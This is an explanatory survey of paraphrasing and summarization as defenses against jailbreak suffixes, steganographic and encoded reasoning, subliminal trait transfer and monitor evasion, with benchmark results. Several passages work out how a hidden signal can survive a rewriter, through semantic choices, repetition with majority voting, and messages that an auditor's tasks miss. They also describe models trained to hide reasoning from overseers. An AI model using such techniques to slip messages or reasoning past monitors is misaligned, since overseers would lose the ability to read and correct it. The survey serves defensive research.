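# Paraphrasing and Summarizing as Safety Measures for AI Systems

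## How rewriting by a second model is meant to make AI systems safer

Several proposals in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, use a language model to paraphrase or summarize text that somebody has reason to distrust. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, and it writes by predicting one token after another. Chatbots are language models, and so are most AI agents, which carry out tasks such as placing orders or editing files. In each proposal, a second model, the rewriter, produces a new version of the distrusted text, and only that version reaches the person or program that will act on it.

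The rewriter can produce a paraphrase, which should keep the whole meaning and change the wording, or a summary, which should keep only what matters for a stated purpose. Suppose a school lets an AI agent buy its supplies, and the agent leaves this note in its log:

> I compared three paper suppliers. Northgate was the cheapest at £212, but I ordered from Aldous at £240 because it delivers on Tuesday. I also copied the full supplier list, including bank details, to an outside folder. The order time was 09:14.

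A paraphrase might read:

> I compared paper prices from three companies. Northgate had the lowest price, £212, but I bought from Aldous for £240 because it can deliver on Tuesday. I also copied the complete supplier list, with bank details, to a folder outside the school's system. The order went through at 9:14.

And a summary for whoever checks the spending:

> The agent bought paper from Aldous for £240, which was £28 above the lowest offer, to get it by Tuesday.

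The paraphrase lost the clipped style, the digit 3 and the odd "Kindly note", none of which matters to the school. But if the agent had agreed with another copy of itself that "kindly" stands for something, the other copy can no longer read that message. Information carried by wording, format or word order is a surface signal. If the agent instead sent its message by choosing Aldous, the more expensive supplier, the message survives, because a faithful paraphrase has to report which supplier got the order. Information carried by what a text states, such as which facts it includes or how it judges them, is a semantic signal.

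The summary left out much more, including the sentence about the outside folder. A bookkeeper would not object, but that sentence was the only one a security officer would have needed.

### Four places for a rewriter

Developers can place the second model between a user and the model that answers. They train models to refuse certain requests, and attackers try to get around this with adversarial suffixes, which are strings, found by automated search, that make a model comply when it would otherwise refuse. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used suffixes of 20 tokens, which a search program had adjusted over 500 steps against two open models. Such strings usually look like gibberish. A stranger might write to the school's agent, ask for the suppliers' bank details and append one. The request would be in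 plain words, but the suffix would keep the agent from refusing it as it was trained to.

Jain and colleagues had another model paraphrase the prompt before the agent read it. When this works, the paraphrase restates the ordinary instruction accurately but doesn't reproduce the gibberish suffix closely enough for it to take effect. The agent then receives only the request for bank details, which it can refuse. Paraphrasing the prompt can therefore only restore a refusal that the developer has already trained in, and it does little for a model that would have handed over the details without the suffix.

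A rewriter can also work on a model's own reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) explains that the usual model design allows only a fixed number of sequential computing steps for each token, so a longer calculation has to pass through written words. A monitor, meaning a model or person that reads an AI system's activity to find harmful behavior, can read those words too.

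Rewriting by a second model is meant to counter steganography, which is hiding a message in text that looks ordinary. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) draws on a scenario that Simmons described in 1984, in which prisoners try to agree on an escape plan through messages that a warden reads. In a chain of thought, the same model sends the message and later receives it, and the monitor is the warden. Researchers call it encoded reasoning when a model's text contains reasoning steps in a form that its overseers cannot read.

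Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, built a small example of hidden reasoning. They deliberately trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, to encode an intermediate result about the user's politics in its choice of a harmless-looking opening sentence. The model then gave opinions that matched the user's 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it had to answer without intermediate steps. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) finds that models learn to hide a known piece of information more easily than they learn to compute in the hidden form. As of October 2025, according to Schulz, nobody had shown a model encoding its reasoning to a significant degree without instruction or training to do so. The placement is therefore mainly a precaution against a problem that researchers expect.

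The rewriter paraphrases part of the model's reasoning before the model continues or answers. If the agent had left the word "kindly" as a marker for its own later use, the marker is gone by the next step. Roger and Greenblatt want the rewriter to be weaker than the model whose reasoning it rewrites, because a rewriter that cannot read the hidden content should not be able to preserve it either. However, a weak rewriter may garble reasoning it does not understand.

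Text also passes from one model to another through training. Distillation trains one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. The school's software supplier might train a cheaper model on a million of the agent's notes. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) considers a developer who distrusts the teacher because it is capable enough that nobody can rule out hidden aims. The developer wants a weaker student to learn the teacher's skills without picking up any hidden aims.

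Filters can remove openly malicious text, but this does not prevent subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from training text that does not mention the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers give a teacher a bias, such as a preference for cats, and collect its answers to unrelated questions. They train a student on those answers, then ask it about topics related to the bias. The student's answers can show the same bias.

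In this case, the trait can pass from teacher to student without anyone hiding it on purpose, and the developers who inspect the data do not see it. A rewriter would paraphrase the data before training, in the hope that the trait depends on the teacher's phrasing. The choice of paraphrasing model matters a good deal. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had the biased teacher itself paraphrase texts whose content they had fixed, and the student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal still rose by up to 19 percentage points.

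A rewriter can therefore add traces of its own. Choosing one from a different model family than the student's might keep the student from picking them up, since *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that subliminal learning does not appear when teacher and student come from different base models. This may not be enough, however, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites newer work in which traits passed between models when the questions covered a broad enough range.

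The last place for a second model is between an agent's record and its monitor. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes single interactions at the AI company Anthropic that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which a model cuts down to a few hundred. A record that long can hide wrongdoing by either the user or the agent. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the page or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A monitor can't tell which from one request but might from a few hundred viewed together, so the company also has a model summarize the summaries (hierarchical summarization).

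A summary may also leave out wording that would have misled the monitor, but the summarizer still has to read that wording and could be misled by it. Sumers and colleagues keep the summarizer's exact prompt secret to make the summarizer harder to attack.

A rewriter that protects a model from a suffix should remove the attack, but one that feeds a monitor has to keep any harmful act in the text, because the monitor is there to find it. The spending summary of the school's log would have failed this second requirement, however accurate it was about the paper.

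### Earlier attempts with pictures and watermarks

The common hope is that the harm is in details that a rewrite discards, while the usefulness is in the meaning, which it keeps. For a monitor, the details to discard are excess length and any slanted wording. This hope is most plausible for the gibberish suffix. It does not apply to the choice of Aldous, because a rewrite that preserves meaning cannot remove a signal that is part of the meaning.

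Computer vision researchers had tried a similar defense on pictures. Changes to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a wrong label. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) put an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, in front of the classifier. Because the autoencoder had learned only from normal pictures, its output should resemble a normal picture. Against attackers who did not know about the defense, the classifier correctly labeled more than 99% of attacked handwritten digits for nine of the ten attacks tested. Attackers who knew everything about the defense fooled it every time. Picking one of several autoencoders at random brought accuracy back up to 80% when attackers could not see the defense's internals. Within six months, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (Carlini and Wagner,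 2017) described an attack that defeated MagNet under those conditions too.

The idea came back with better image generators. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to a picture and then removes it step by step with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), too much noise erases what the picture shows, while too little leaves the attack in place.

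Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, describe how DiffPure's main result fell in later evaluations. The original paper reported that the classifier still labeled 70.64% of attacked pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The figure was about 46% in two later evaluations and 16.8% in a third, which held the method's internal randomness fixed. Yuezhang and Wei also found that purification moved the pictures further from their clean originals, in one setting from a distance of about 1.1 to about 3.6. They attribute the remaining protection partly to the diffusion model mapping many similar inputs to nearly the same output, and partly to randomness that misled the attacker's search. The defense therefore helped, but much less than its designers had measured and for different reasons than the one they had suggested.

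Jain and colleagues present paraphrasing prompts as the text counterpart of these image defenses. They also thought text might be easier to defend than images. An attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts in any direction but has to jump from one token to another when searching over words, and the text attacks available in 2023 needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images.

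The other precursor is an attack, in which someone rewrites a text to remove its watermark. A text watermark is a statistical mark that lets the provider of a model recognize the model's output later. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common version, in which a secret key divides the vocabulary into a green and a red list before each token. The model favors green tokens, and a detector checks whether a text has more of them than chance would give. The watermark is purely a surface signal because it lies in the choice of tokens.

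In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) found that heavy paraphrasing cut the detection of watermarked text from 100% to 57.2% while, by their measure, largely preserving its meaning. They also found that a provider could still catch 80% to 97% of the paraphrases if it stored everything its model had written and searched the store for passages with similar content. The search still worked because the paraphraser had changed the wording but kept the meaning, as intended.

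To help watermarks survive paraphrasing, designers moved the mark from word choice into the meaning of whole sentences, but a paraphrase can still remove it. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *AliMark* that detection under one such scheme fell from 91% to 22% after a paraphrase by GPT-3.5. The scheme tied the mark in each sentence to the sentence before it, and the paraphraser kept splitting and merging sentences. Their own method tries to realign the split and merged sentences, and it beat the earlier schemes under most of the paraphrasers they tried. Luan and colleagues, who did not test AliMark, found that no scheme in their comparison stayed reliably detectable after paraphrasing by either GPT-3.5 Turbo or the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna.

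### What to ask of a study

This history suggests three questions for any experiment with a rewriter. The first is what the rewrite removed. For prompts, this is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden behavior. For hidden messages, the measure is channel capacity, the most information, in bits, that can reliably pass from sender to receiver. For training data, it is how much of the teacher's trait shows up in the student. For a monitor, the main concern is whether the rewrite removed anything it should have kept.

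Rewriting can also distort the original. DiffPure's pictures drifted away from their originals, and a paraphrased instruction can drift from what the user asked for. A figure for how many attacks a rewriter removes means little without a measure of this distortion, since a rewriter that replaced every text with a blank page would remove every attack.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense it faces. MagNet looked excellent until testers tried adaptive attacks on it. In the white-box case the attacker knows the whole defense, including the model weights (the numbers set by training), and in the gray-box case only part of it. Jain and colleagues consider the gray-box case more realistic for commercial language models, whose weights are secret, and treat white-box robustness as an aspiration. When the rewriter operates during training, there may be no attacker, but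 Schulz points out that the model itself may learn an encoding that survives paraphrasing, because training strengthens whatever leads to good answers.

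## Theory of what a meaning-preserving rewrite can remove

Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, sets a limit on what rewriting can do to a hidden message. Call the message M, the text that carries it T, and the rewritten text T′. The mutual information I(M; T) is the number of bits by which reading T reduces a reader's uncertainty about M. It is zero when the text gives no clue. If the rewriter works from T alone, then

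I(M; T′) ≤ I(M; T)

No processing of a text, whether by a fixed rule or with random choices, can increase the information it contains about something else. This result is called the data processing inequality. If the school's agent hid only one bit of a message in its log, a paraphrase of the log cannot contain two bits of that message.

However, the inequality also holds when the rewrite removes nothing. The two sides are equal whenever T′ keeps all the information about M that was in T, as it would if the rewriter copied the log word for word or wrote it out backwards.

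The inequality also requires that the rewriter has no information about M except through T. One of the paraphrasers Roger and Greenblatt tested also receives the user's question. If the hidden message is an intermediate result, such as the user's politics inferred from a biography, a rewriter that receives the biography could infer the same result and let it influence the new wording. The inequality also doesn't cover information the sender and receiver already share. Two copies of one model have the same training, so they can reach the same conclusion without communicating.

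### Random rewording and swapped codes

Suppose a model writes a numbered list whenever an equation is coming and a bulleted list otherwise. A rewriter that turned every numbered list into a bulleted one, and vice versa, would not remove the signal, because the receiver would only have to learn that the code is reversed. This rule is one-to-one, meaning that different originals always get different rewrites, so anyone who knows the rule can undo it. A rewriter that always used bullets would remove the signal, and so would one that tossed a coin to choose each list's format, because the new format would no longer depend on the old one.

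The list example comes from Fabien Roger, who discussed this problem with a reader in the comments on *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, his 2025 post about training models on paraphrased reasoning. The reader suspected that paraphrasing might be close to a one-to-one substitution, in which case a model could learn the translated code. Roger agreed with that inference but hoped that his paraphraser removed the information by standardizing the text and sampling its words at random. The randomness has to be fresh each time, because a substitution rule chosen at random once and then applied throughout is still one-to-one.

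Roger did not know where real paraphrasing falls between a pure substitution and a complete reshuffling of the wording. After looking at the paraphrases, he said he would be very surprised if they broke less than about a fifth of the link between wording and content.

Some evidence suggests that language models reword less randomly than one might expect. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences and then paraphrase their own output, for 15 rounds. Each version came to resemble the one from two rounds earlier, with an average similarity of 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.60 for Llama3-70B (1 means identical). The pattern persisted when the researchers raised the randomness setting, varied the instructions or switched between models. After several rounds, a model could predict the previous version from the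 current one almost as easily as it could predict the current one from the previous, as it could if the rewording were a reversible code.

The first paraphrase was much harder to reverse, though, and a typical defense paraphrases only once. If two different wordings of a sentence end up in the same cycle, the rewriter has standardized them and removed the signal in the wording, but if they end up in different cycles, a receiver could still tell them apart. Measuring how similar a text is to its own earlier versions doesn't show which of these happens.

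### When the rewriter changes only some of the markers

Between the two extremes, a rewriter changes a marker some of the time. Take a marker with two options, such as a pair of synonyms, and let p be the probability that the rewriter flips it. If both options are equally likely to flip, the channel capacity of one marker is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A sender can increase reliability by repeating the same bit in five steps of a chain of thought, and the receiver can take the majority value.

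| Flip probability p | Capacity per marker | Chance of misreading a bit repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never flips) | 1 bit | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 bits | 5.8% |
| 0.5 (coin toss) | 0 bits | 50% |
| 1 (always flips) | 1 bit | 0%, if the receiver knows to reverse the code |

With p = 0.2, the receiver misreads a single marker 20% of the time. To make a majority vote over five markers wrong, the rewriter has to flip at least three. It flips exactly three with probability 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.12%, exactly four with probability 0.64%, and all five with probability 0.03%, for a total of 5.8%. Over 21 steps, the error falls to about 0.1%. Repetition fails to reduce the error only at p = 0.5.

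A paraphraser that disrupts part of a surface signal may therefore achieve little against a sender that repeats the signal. Suppose Roger's "fifth" meant that the paraphraser reset one marker in five by coin toss. Each marker would then have a one in ten chance of being wrong, and a receiver that took the majority of five copies would misread the bit less than 1% of the time.

These figures assume that the rewriter treats each marker independently. If it either flipped all five or left all five alone, the error would stay at 20% however often the sender repeated the bit. A house style would remove even more of the message, provided the rewriter applied it consistently. Suppose the rewriter replaces a rare word with a common one 80% of the time and never does the reverse. A single surviving rare word then reveals the message, and if the sender uses the rare word in each of five steps, at least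 one survives 67% of the time.

Repetition also slows the sender down, which matters more for hidden reasoning than for a hidden message. Suppose a model has to carry out ten hidden steps, each of which needs a one-bit result from the step before. If it spreads each result over five rewritten steps, it needs fifty rewritten steps in total and gets all ten results right only about 55% of the time. A single yes-or-no message, such as whether to go ahead with a plan, would need only five.

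For longer messages, Roger and Greenblatt measure how often a decoder recovers all n bits of a message after the rewrite. If it succeeds a fraction f of the time and otherwise learns nothing useful, the capacity is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

For long messages this is close to f × n. For the single bit that the agent repeated five times, with f = 0.942, it gives 0.68 bits. The formula underestimates the capacity when a decoder often gets most of a long message right, because it treats a message with one wrong bit as completely scrambled. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other approximations and found that the choice made little difference to their results.

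### Signals in format, wording and meaning

Anwar and colleagues distinguish three kinds of hidden signal. A structural signal is in the formatting or characters, such as extra spaces, invisible characters or letters that look alike but have different codes. A syntactic signal is in the choice of words and sentence forms, such as "big" instead of "large" where either would do. Both are surface signals. A semantic signal is in the meaning, such as the agent's choice of Aldous.

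An ordinary program can remove many structural signals by converting all characters and spacing to a standard form. Removing syntactic signals requires a rewriter that can say the same thing another way. The data processing inequality helps explain why a faithful paraphrase keeps semantic signals.

Let S be the meaning of the original text. If the paraphrase is lossless, a reader can recover S from T′, so T′ must contain at least as much information about the hidden message as S does. Together with the data processing inequality, this gives

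I(M; S) ≤ I(M; T′) ≤ I(M; T)

An ideal paraphraser would write a new text using only the meaning of the original. It would reach the lower limit, I(M; S), so it would remove every surface signal and keep every semantic one.

Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, study a related case. Their sender chooses a meaning, a fixed random rule picks one of the wordings that express it, and the receiver looks only at the meaning. If every meaning has exactly one wording, the capacity for hidden messages is the same as in the older theory, which had no separate level for meaning. If several wordings share a meaning, the capacity cannot exceed the older value, as long as the model allows no extra tolerance at the level of meaning, and in their examples it was lower. This supports the idea that a rewriter removes information by making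 different wordings interchangeable. But a real receiver sees the wording, so the result carries over only to a paraphraser that, like their rule, picks its wording at random based on the meaning alone.

The argument about semantic signals depends on the paraphrase being lossless, and real paraphrases often aren't. Linguists don't agree on what a paraphrase is, and many definitions require only a similar meaning. A rewriter that drops or blurs facts might remove a semantic signal by accident, but it might just as easily drop something the reader needed. Anwar and colleagues also found semantic signals that survived even though the paraphraser had damaged other content.

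It is also often unclear what counts as part of the meaning. Suppose the agent describes one supplier warmly and another coolly, and the difference in tone is the signal. A rewriter told to keep the agent's assessment has to preserve that difference, while one told to report only prices and dates can remove it. Similarly, Anwar and colleagues count the order in which a mathematical solution tries different methods as a possible semantic signal, although a rewriter could sometimes change the order without affecting the answer.

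A summary can remove some semantic signals. If the bookkeeper needs only the total spent, the summary can leave out the supplier's name, which removes the signal in the choice of Aldous. But a signal in the total itself would survive.

### A rewriter that is weak enough to trust

A rewriter that can read a hidden message may carry it over into the new wording, either by mistake or because it shares the first model's hidden aims. In most experiments, Roger and Greenblatt therefore had GPT-4 write the text and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite it. They expected the weaker model to preserve the text's quality because rewriting an answer is often easier than writing one.

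They also describe two ways a weak rewriter can fail. Sometimes it understands the text but can't produce an alternative. A model might explain an abstract idea with one example out of hundreds, or generate a large prime number for encryption software. The rewriter may suspect that the choice carries a message but be unable to think of another good example or find another prime. Other times, it doesn't understand the text well enough to know what it can change. Whether it can swap two successive function calls may depend on the rest of the code, and if it can't tell, it has to leave them in order or risk breaking the program.

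Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing the first model for choices that are hard to rewrite. An evaluator could mark it down for using an obscure example where a standard one exists, or a prime number that does not come from a common cryptographic library. This would make rewriting easier but would also rule out some good answers. Roger and Greenblatt warn that the whole approach might reduce quality too much if the best model in use becomes far more capable than the best model that cannot hide messages.

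Some hidden content looks like ordinary content, for instance a made-up acronym. A cautious rewriter copies an acronym it doesn't know, since it might be real, so it has to notice the message before it can remove it. Roger and Greenblatt give a rough estimate for this case. Suppose a text hides n bits, and the sending model (which later has to read its own message) and the rewriter each notice the hidden content a fraction q of the time. The message gets through when the rewriter misses it, with probability 1 − q, and the model at the other end spots it, with probability q. On average, about

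nq(1 − q)

bits pass. With 30 bits, the length of some of their test messages, and q = 0.5, this is 7.5 bits. A rewriter that notices 90% of the hidden content still lets 2.7 bits through if the receiver is equally good.

The estimate uses the same q for both models, but a deliberately weak rewriter would detect less than the receiver. If the receiver detects the content 90% of the time and the rewriter only 30%, about 19 of the 30 bits pass. Weakness makes the rewriter trustworthy, but it also makes it less effective against this kind of content. This limitation doesn't apply to surface signals, because a rewriter can destroy a pattern of synonyms without detecting it.

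Roger and Greenblatt also assume that what one model detects is uncorrelated with what the other detects. If the correlation is r, the estimate becomes nq(1 − q)(1 − r). A rewriter built from the same model as the receiver would probably detect much the same things, so r would be close to 1 and very little would pass. But a developer who distrusts that model has little reason to trust a copy of it to do the rewriting.

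### The steganographic gap

Bits are an awkward measure of hidden reasoning because an intermediate result usually follows from the question. A reader with unlimited computing power could work out the result without seeing the text, so under the strict definition of information, the text adds none. A real model may still need the written result to get the answer right.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring information by how much it helps readers with limited abilities. For example, an encrypted message strictly contains the same information as the plain text, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other, but a person can use only the plain text. Decryption therefore increases the usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for this measure. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains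 that this doesn't contradict the original inequality, because processing creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. A paraphrase could also do this, either by putting a coded remark into plain words for a monitor or by making a message easier for the intended receiver to pick up.

Anwar and colleagues use this idea to define the steganographic gap, which is how much more a suspected receiver gains from a text than an independent reader does. An auditor chooses a task with known answers and has both models attempt it, once with the text and once without. Let U be the best average score a model can reach, Y the correct answer, X the task materials and Z the text. Each model's gain is

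I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

and the gap is the receiver's gain minus the independent reader's gain.

Suppose the school's auditor asks another copy of the agent, and an unrelated model, to predict which of two suppliers the agent will use next. Without the agent's note, both are right 50% of the time. With the note, the copy is right 90% of the time and the unrelated model 60%. Their gains are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points. Anwar and colleagues also divide the gap by the receiver's gain. The receiver here is the copy, so the result is 0.75, meaning that three quarters of what the copy gained from the note was unavailable to the unrelated model. A rewriter can close the gap by taking information away from the copy or by making it clear to the unrelated model, and the second is better for a monitor.

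A signal can influence a decision without producing a gap. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write summaries of loan applications whose tone depended on the applicant's nationality, and then to decide on the loan from the summary. A version of the model without this training could predict the decision from the summary just as well, with about 88% accuracy. Any capable model could read the signal, so by their definition it was not hidden.

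The size of the gap depends on the task. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in written solutions to mathematics and science problems with a simple cipher but left the digits unchanged. When the task was to give the answer, the gap stayed near zero because the independent reader could follow the numbers. An auditor who checked only the answers would therefore have found nothing wrong. But when the task was to detect remarks the researchers had inserted about being under evaluation, the gap rose sharply with the amount of scrambling.

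The gap also depends on the independent reader, and a more capable model is not always the better reader. Anwar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher and found smaller gaps with readers based on GPT-4.1 than with readers based on the newer GPT-5. They suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help with decoding, or that the newer model's stricter safeguards interfered with it.

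A reader that is too weak can cause a false alarm. In one of Anwar and colleagues' mathematical examples, the text is a noisy measurement of the correct answer and contains no hidden message. A competent receiver using the text answers correctly 69% of the time, while a reader that always gives the same answer is correct 50% of the time, a gap of 19 points. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several independent readers, since a gap that persists with capable readers is better evidence of hidden content.

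The gap can also be zero when there is a hidden message. The receiver might deliberately do badly on the auditor's task, or the message might be useful only when combined with something the receiver learns after the test, such as a fact about the system it will work in. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, a sender can hide a message that none of the tasks detects. But the message has to be useless for every task on the list, so each task the auditor adds can only reduce what a sender can hide.

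## Benchmark tests of paraphrasing against adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix should be the easiest thing for a paraphraser to remove, because it depends on its exact tokens. If paraphrasing failed to remove it, there would be little point in trying it on subtler signals.

### The 2023 test

Jain and colleagues used an attack that Zou and colleagues had published earlier in 2023. Its search program, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), finds suffixes by combining random search with information from inside the model about which tokens are worth changing. Jain and colleagues kept to the original limit of 513,000 model evaluations, spread over two open chatbots, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B (7B stands for seven billion weights). They added the suffixes to harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and sent them to those two models and to a third, Alpaca-7B, which the search had not used.

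The paraphraser was GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its whole instruction was "paraphrase the following sentences:", and its output could be at most 100 tokens long.

| Target model | Attack success with suffix | With suffix, after paraphrasing | Harmful request without suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

The last column shows how often each model complied without an attack, which is roughly the best that removing the suffix can achieve. On Vicuna, paraphrasing completely cancelled the suffix's effect. On Guanaco, the suffix raised compliance by 65 percentage points, and paraphrasing removed 63 of them.

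Paraphrasing barely helped Alpaca because the model had few refusals to restore. Alpaca complied with 95% of the harmful requests even without the adversarial suffix, and the suffix raised that rate by only one percentage point.

Alpaca's attack success rate fell seven points below its no-attack level. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt, and Alpaca received its apology instead of the request. Jain and colleagues see this as a possible second benefit, since an attack also has to get past the paraphraser's safety training. This helps only if the paraphraser has such training, and a cautious paraphraser might also refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

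On Vicuna, paraphrasing did not turn any failed attack into a successful one. The paper's text describes a drop from 74 successful attacks to 5, which doesn't match the 79% in its table. The numbers are consistent if 74 is the number of attacks that paraphrasing stopped.

Jain and colleagues tested how paraphrasing harmless instructions affects a model's answers, using AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares those answers with a reference model's. Scores fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. The researchers suspect that part of the loss came from rare cases in which GPT-3.5 answered the instruction instead of rewriting it. If a user asked for a cake recipe, for example, Vicuna might receive a finished recipe and thank the user for the information. They also expected larger losses for prompts that contain worked examples.

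Because of this loss of quality, they recommend paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags as suspicious. Their detector measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. It caught nearly all the suffixes but also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. Refusing that many ordinary prompts would be unacceptable, but paraphrasing them might be acceptable. If the flagged prompts are typical, a 10% loss of quality on a tenth of prompts averages out to about 1% overall.

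The same tests included retokenization, a much lighter change that splits words into unusual pieces without altering the text. It cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but the success rate of harmful requests without a suffix rose from 6% to 11%. The model had apparently learned to refuse harmful requests split in the usual way, so splitting them differently weakened the refusals as well as the attack. Paraphrasing had the same side effect in some later tests.

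Jain and colleagues also tested the white-box case, an attacker who has the paraphraser's weights. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser because its weights are public, and found an input that made it reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly. A paraphraser therefore can't be relied on to drop gibberish in this case. They thought the attack would be harder if the weights were secret, but did not test this.

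### Scrambled copies and a majority vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, used random typing errors instead of a paraphraser. Their defense works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a random share of the characters in each, for example 10%.
2. Have the target model answer every copy.
3. Classify each answer as harmful or not.
4. Return one of the harmful answers if more than half are harmful, and one of the others if not.

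The method relies on suffixes being fragile. Some kinds of random change to 10% of a suffix's characters reduced its success rate to below 1%.

The vote matters because a single scrambled copy may leave enough of the suffix intact. Let α be the probability that one scrambled copy fails to produce a harmful answer. With N independent copies, the defense succeeds with probability

P = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

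where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If α is 0.8, a single copy stops the attack 80% of the time and a vote over ten copies stops it 99.4% of the time. But if α is 0.2, the vote stops it only 3.3% of the time, which is worse than using one scrambled copy. Voting amplifies whatever most of the copies do, just as a majority vote makes a repeated hidden bit easier to read.

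Robey and colleagues derived α from the assumption that an attack fails exactly when at least k characters of its suffix change. This is reasonable for gibberish suffixes, but a fluent request keeps its meaning despite a few typing errors, so its α can be close to zero.

Without a defense, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. With more than six copies of the prompt, each with characters replaced at random positions, both rates fell below 1%. Using just two copies requires only one extra answer from the target model, and it lowered the rates to 13.9% and 3.1%, because the attack then succeeds only if the model gives harmful answers to both.

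The defense requires the target model to write N answers per prompt instead of one, with N typically up to 20. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs about 256,000 model calls to produce one suffix, so the attack takes much more computation. This comparison makes the defense look somewhat more efficient than it is, because an attacker can reuse a suffix many times, while the defender must generate the extra answers for every prompt, and most prompts are harmless.

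The typing errors also made the models less accurate on ordinary questions. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, fell from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna and from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2.

Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack of their own. GCG's search can't work directly through random character changes, so they ran it against a simplified stand-in for the defense. The new suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones. This is some evidence that the defense is robust to GCG, but little evidence that it would withstand attackers who use a different kind of search.

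### Voting over rewrites that keep the meaning

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey and colleagues suggested paraphrases as a gentler alternative to typing errors. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) built this version in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. They kept SmoothLLM's vote and used seven kinds of rewrite: correcting the spelling, putting verbs into the past tense, replacing words with synonyms, translating into French, summarizing, paraphrasing, and reformatting the text. The target model rewrites each copy in one call and answers it in another, so seven copies take 14 calls, not counting the judge that classifies the answers.

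They also trained a small network to choose the rewrites for each prompt. It earned a reward when the target model refused an attack or answered a harmless prompt correctly. The network in effect learned to recognize attacks and change them more, using mostly summaries and reformatting on attacks and mostly spelling or tense changes on harmless prompts.

Ji and colleagues tested GCG along with two attacks that produce readable prompts. In PAIR, one language model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's response. AutoDAN starts from handwritten prompts and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which combines and varies the most successful ones. For the results below, they generated attacks for 50 harmful requests against an undefended Vicuna-13B and then tried the same prompts with each defense in place.

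| Defense | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.9% |
| One paraphrase, as in Jain and colleagues | 20% | 36% | 50% | 72.2% |
| SmoothLLM, replacing characters | 0% | 46% | 56% | 58.7% |
| Vote over paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 52% | 76.0% |
| Vote over summaries | 4% | 28% | 28% | 63.1% |
| Vote, rewrites chosen by the network | 2% | 20% | 26% | 84.4% |

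Adding typing errors worked best against the suffix, but paraphrasing worked better against the readable attacks and did less damage to harmless prompts. Voting over paraphrases gave almost the same results as paraphrasing once, except perhaps on GCG. This fits the formula for the vote, since a vote can't help much when the attack survives in about half the paraphrases.

Summaries stopped more of the readable attacks than paraphrases did. PAIR often puts a request inside a story, such as one where the crime is legal, and a summary may leave the story out. But summaries also left out more of what harmless users wanted. The network avoided most of this loss by rarely summarizing harmless prompts. It was trained on GCG and PAIR attacks, which may have made those tests easier. However, it also did slightly better than summaries alone on AutoDAN, which was not in its training data.

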